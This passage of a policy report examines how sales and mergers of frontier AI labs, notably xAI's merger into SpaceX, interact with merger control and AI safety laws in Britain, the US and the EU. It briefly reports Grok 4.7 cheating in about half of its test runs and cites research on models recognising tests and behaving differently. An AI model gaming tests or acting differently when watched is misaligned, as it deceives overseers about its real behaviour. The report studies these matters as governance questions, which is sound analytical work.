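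These failures mostly concern product safety and provide little evidence about whether xAI's models could cause a catastrophe. The weak framework and late report are more relevant to that danger, although a company can test its models more carefully than its reports show.

### Grok under SpaceX

SpaceX's prospectus warned investors that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot, Grok, carry "heightened risks", including explicit images of people who had not consented. SpaceX was still offering both modes four months after the merger, and presented them as a way to give users more flexibility and control.

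*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the companies had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of the images. That sum, about 0.2% of the price put on xAI, is a poor measure of the total danger because accounting rules generally require a company to set money aside only for losses that are probable and that it can estimate.

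A ban could cost SpaceX far more. The company warned that the investigations could shut it out of some markets, as had happened before. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether a ban would cover only xAI or all of SpaceX. The company also depends on Apple's and Google's app stores, which can remove apps that break their content rules.

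X's conduct had legal consequences for SpaceX even before SpaceX owned X. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, over violations by X. At the time, SpaceX and X had little in common except Musk. Keeping xAI separate might therefore not have protected SpaceX completely, but the merger gave regulators a more direct connection between SpaceX and X.

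Some investors thought SpaceX had disclosed too little. SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds, complained that SpaceX's IPO filing omitted a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI "is being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the group also asked whether SpaceX should test xAI's assets for a loss of value.

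Such a test would not show whether SpaceX had overpaid. When one company buys another from outsiders, its accounts normally include the purchase price, and a later write-down can show that the buyer overpaid. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX combined their accounts at the old values. Their combined assets were $92 billion at the end of 2025, so the $250 billion price never appeared on the balance sheet.

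In the June prospectus, SpaceX expected to sell shares at $135 each, about 28% above the merger price after adjusting for the split. The company had lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's bankers evidently thought investors would accept Grok's risks, but most of the business was rockets and satellites, and an investor could have bought the shares for Starlink while considering Grok a burden.

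In December 2026, ten months after the merger, the security startup Gray Swan reported that Grok 4.7 had cheated in 50.9% of its test runs. Without comparable results from before the merger, that figure can't show whether SpaceX's ownership made Grok better or worse.

### Reputation and price

xAI's $250 billion valuation in the merger is weak evidence that a safety reputation is worth nothing, because no outside company had to decide what xAI was worth given its safety record, and no rival bid for it. Musk had shaped xAI's reputation himself and had little reason to demand a discount for it.

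The deal also doesn't test how many staff and customers a careful lab loses when it is sold, because Musk controlled both companies. People who objected to him had probably avoided xAI already. Some employees left around the time of the merger, but a change of owner is unlikely to be the reason.

The funding round is somewhat better evidence, since outsiders invested in xAI after the Hitler posts and the weak safety grades. But they had probably agreed on the price before the image scandal spread in January, and they may have been paying largely for xAI's data centers. SpaceX now rents some of that computing capacity to Anthropic, which can use it whatever it thinks of Grok.

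Nobody knows what xAI would have been worth with a better safety record. SpaceX admits that it has few customers for its AI products compared with some competitors. Grok's behavior may have deterred cautious businesses, or they may have preferred other models. A sale to the highest outside bidder would have given better evidence of how xAI's record affected its value, especially if only some bidders sold to banks and hospitals. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had the power to refuse Musk's 2025 bid for control of the company.

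## What regulators can review and which safety duties survive a sale

Merger control applies only to deals that bring businesses under a new common owner. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before and after SpaceX bought xAI, so competition officials had little reason to examine the purchase. Newer laws on frontier model safety apply to whoever develops a model, whether or not the company was recently sold. Legislators did not design either kind of law to make buyers keep an acquired lab's promises.

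### When a partnership counts as a merger

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before completing them. The law firm Mintz (2026) explains that this duty applies only when someone acquires "assets or stock". Non-voting shares generally don't count, and neither do non-exclusive licences or job offers, which may be one reason so many of the deals described earlier used them. A deal that needs no filing can still break competition law, but officials have to notice it before they can act, and the staff may have moved by then.

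British companies don't have to report their deals to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can open a case itself. To have jurisdiction, it must find that:

- two businesses, or parts of businesses, have come under common ownership or control;
- the target's UK sales exceed a threshold (£70 million in 2024), or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK;
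- no more than four months have passed since the deal took effect or its main facts became known, whichever is later.

An investor can have three levels of control over a company. With "material influence", it can affect the company's policy, perhaps because the company depends on it for money or computing power. With de facto control, it can decide that policy without owning a majority, and with legal control, it usually holds most of the votes. Moving up a level counts as a new merger, even if the investor has owned its stake for years.

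The European Commission reviews a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control, not just influence, and normally only if the companies' sales are large enough. A lab worth billions can have sales too small to qualify.

### Four British decisions

The CMA has examined four of the partnerships described earlier. The only one it treated as a merger was Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in which Microsoft bought no shares.

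| Partnership | Decision | Had control changed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, through staff, know-how and a licence | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | Too small to review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No, Google lacked even material influence | No power to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not since Microsoft gained material influence in 2019 | No power to review |

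Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets" from Inflection, which any company can buy separately on the open market. Each employee had chosen to resign, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned its chatbot and technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected this argument because AI models go out of date quickly unless a skilled team keeps improving them, which makes the team the core of the business. Microsoft had hired nearly all of the team, and the CMA found it could continue its plans for consumer products at Microsoft. The CMA thought a team with the right know-how could count as a business even without the licence.

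The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Few people in Britain used its chatbot, Pi, and rivals could copy the features that made it different. A company that hired most of Anthropic's researchers could expect the CMA to claim jurisdiction in the same way, and would find it much harder to argue that the deal had not removed an important competitor.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Anthropic has grown so much since then that its UK sales would very probably exceed the threshold today, even though Parliament raised it to £100 million in January 2025. Since that change, the CMA can also review a deal if one company has UK sales above £350 million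 and supplies at least a third of some product there, and the other company has some link to the UK, even if it sells very little there.

*Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) examines whether Google might have influence over Anthropic without votes. Google had a right to be consulted on important business issues, but so did other investors. Anthropic also bought computing power and raised money elsewhere, and the companies' internal documents showed that their contact was mostly technical. The terms of these deals can be hard to see from outside. Google's extra rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

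Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the hardest case. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had not investigated then because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by the time OpenAI became important, the four-month period for review had long passed. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return in November 2023 gave the CMA a reason to check whether it had.

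The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, particularly because OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft's computing power. The decision also notes that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements left it out.

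The law firm Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed parts of their partnership in response to the 15-month inquiry, even without a ruling. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quotes Joel Bamford, who ran the CMA's merger work, as warning that the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health". The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*, and pointed to government pressure on regulators to support economic growth. Nobody has shown that this pressure changed the result, but the CMA said there was no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so officials had considerable room for judgment.

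### Washington and Brussels

A January 2025 FTC staff report on Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with AI labs described three risks to competition. The partnerships might make computing power and engineers harder for other labs to get, make it expensive for a lab to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies confidential information to use in their own models. The staff noted that the agreements did not rule out a later purchase of the whole lab, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported the report only in part. Ferguson became the agency's chair three days later.

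A year later, Ferguson said the FTC was starting to examine whether companies should have reported their AI licence-and-hire deals. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) separates the concern that companies may be choosing this structure to avoid filing from the concern that a deal may cripple a young competitor even though nobody has bought it. On February 4, 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to review such deals, including Meta's with Scale AI. They wrote that the agencies "should not allow these companies to avoid the typical reviews" (quoted in Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

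Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department reportedly opened the investigation soon after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, less than the $20 billion in TNW's account. A court ruling on the deal would affect frontier labs too, even though Groq is not one, because Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired the founder, just as Microsoft did at Inflection.

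The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. It considered the Inflection deal a merger, as the CMA had, but the companies' sales were too small for the Commission to review it without a request from member states. Seven member states had made such requests, but they withdrew them after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review.

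Officials can also act against a large company's conduct without reviewing a merger. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the CMA opened a new investigation of Microsoft's software licensing in the first half of 2026. Such a case can address unfair terms, but it does not decide who may own a lab.

### Whether merger review could consider safety

None of these cases was decided on safety grounds. In its two Anthropic decisions, the CMA called the company an "AI safety and research company" but did not consider how Amazon's or Google's stake might affect its safety work. The CMA mentioned the Long-Term Benefit Trust in the Google decision only because it wanted to know whether any trustee had worked for Google.

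Officials could consider safety indirectly, as part of a product's quality. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, it similarly treated privacy as something on which professional networks compete. If banks choose between two labs partly on safety, a merger of those labs could leave both with less reason to be careful. But this argument works only when a deal reduces competition. Apple has no frontier model that competes with Claude, so officials reviewing an Apple bid for Anthropic would have little reason to ask whether Apple meant to keep Anthropic's safety framework.

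National-security law is broader. Under a 2021 British law, ministers can block a purchase or set conditions on it, and buyers of some AI companies must notify them in advance. The equivalent American committee reviews purchases by foreign buyers, so it would not normally examine one by Apple. Both governments look for threats to the state, and they may not see a domestic buyer that tests its models less carefully as one.

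### Whom the safety laws bind after a sale

Safety laws regulate the models more directly. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and amendments have since brought it close to California's law. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and sets stricter rules for models it classes as a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in that class.

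| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Central duty of the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Can a new owner change the framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if the new one still satisfies the act |
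| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

If a buyer acquires all of a lab's shares, the lab still exists as a company and keeps its legal duties. In California those duties may grow, because the $500 million test includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product when Meta tried to buy it, but if it had trained a large enough model, a sale would have brought it under the heavier rules at once.

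The duties of a buyer that takes only the model and other assets are less certain. California's definition of a developer depends on who trained the model, and a buyer of a finished model has not trained it. The buyer would probably become a developer once it trained the model further, because the computing used in the original training counts towards the total. But the statute has no explicit rule for successors, and no court has decided the question.

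Licensing divides safety duties between two companies. Google trains the Gemini models, so it has the main duties for the model behind Siri, even though Apple decides what Siri may say. In Europe, a licensee can become a provider by changing a model enough. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the changes use more than a third of the computing power used for the original. After a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up and the buyer may both have duties, for different versions of the same model.

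### The right to rewrite a framework

California requires a large developer to follow its safety framework but allows it to change the framework. A buyer that thinks a lab's tests are too slow must have the lab carry them out while they are in the framework. But it can adopt a new framework without them and publish the text and its reasons up to 30 days later, and nobody has to accept those reasons. The new framework must still cover the topics listed in the statute, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds and protects its models from theft, but the statute doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. A framework as lenient as xAI's could probably satisfy it.

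A lab's best-known promises may not be in its compliance framework. Anthropic published a framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. If a buyer cut a voluntary policy, the 30-day rule might not apply, although the buyer still could not lie about what it was doing. The public might also get less information after a sale. As a listed company, Anthropic has to describe its risks to investors, but a parent as large as Apple would report only what mattered to Apple as a whole.

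The EU's rules are more substantive because a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever its own framework says. Most leading labs have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, and under it they give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign. If it bought a lab that had signed, it could withdraw the lab from the code but would have to show the Commission that the lab complied with the AI Act in another way. European law therefore sets a minimum that a sale cannot remove, though a careful lab's promises may go well beyond it.

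New York's amended act is unusual in dealing with ownership directly. It requires large developers to file a statement of their main owners with a new state office and update it when ownership changes. Officials would learn about a new owner from the filing, but the requirement would not let them object to one.

Neither state law lets customers, researchers or charities sue a developer for breaking its framework. But California protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and lets them sue over retaliation. These employees are the most likely to know whether a new owner has stopped running the tests. A fine may not worry the owner much, since Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

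Publishing a framework may also become less useful as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure works well for simple systems with secret code, but poorly for models that can recognize a test and change their behavior. The comparison relies on one person's ratings, and Rost admits that six cases cannot show whether capable models or weak institutions cause the problem. Still, a buyer could run every test in a lab's old framework and publish the results honestly, and outsiders might learn little if the model recognized the tests and behaved differently.

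### Ways to close the gap

A successor rule would be the simplest improvement. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained one, under which anyone who received all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the developer's duties, as long as the seller kept no rights. Other states could copy this to cover asset sales. The rule would not cover licence-and-hire deals, because the start-up keeps its rights, and it would pass on only statutory duties, not the lab's voluntary promises.

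A stricter law could make the buyer keep the lab's framework for two years unless an outside reviewer found the replacement at least as strong. This would preserve the framework's content, but frameworks go out of date quickly, and their tests can miss new dangers. Reviewers would also struggle to compare a framework that drops one test and adds another. Buyers would pay less for labs with demanding frameworks because they would inherit more duties, so founders who hoped to sell might write weaker frameworks from the start.

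Fan and Nguyen propose changing the board instead, by having state corporate law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and set up a system for holding managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen model the proposal on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They accept that it would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

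The committee would make it harder for a board to say it did not know about a risk, but it would be a weak protection in a sale. After a full purchase, the buyer elects the directors and could choose three experts who share its views. The proposal does not let the committee veto a release or a sale, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The proposal also covers start-ups, so the law would have to state that the duty continues when a start-up becomes part of Google or Apple. A lab could also avoid the requirement by reincorporating in a state without it, because a company's internal rules generally come from the state where it is incorporated.

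Attorneys general can impose stronger conditions, as California and Delaware did on OpenAI in 2025. Those conditions cover the substance of safety decisions, and both states can enforce them. But the states had this power because they supervise charities and a charity controlled OpenAI. They have no similar power over Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, not a charity. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, state officials could only ask the court for conditions.

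Legislators could give attorneys general the power to approve any sale of a frontier lab. Officials could then bargain while the buyer still needed their approval. But officials may want less caution, and a government with a veto over sales could demand that a buyer remove limits like those the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping. A law could reduce this danger by allowing only conditions that preserve or strengthen existing protections, and by letting a court review them.

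Congress is considering rules that would apply regardless of who owns the lab, though none had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A buyer could still discard the lab's old framework, but it would need that approval before releasing the next model.
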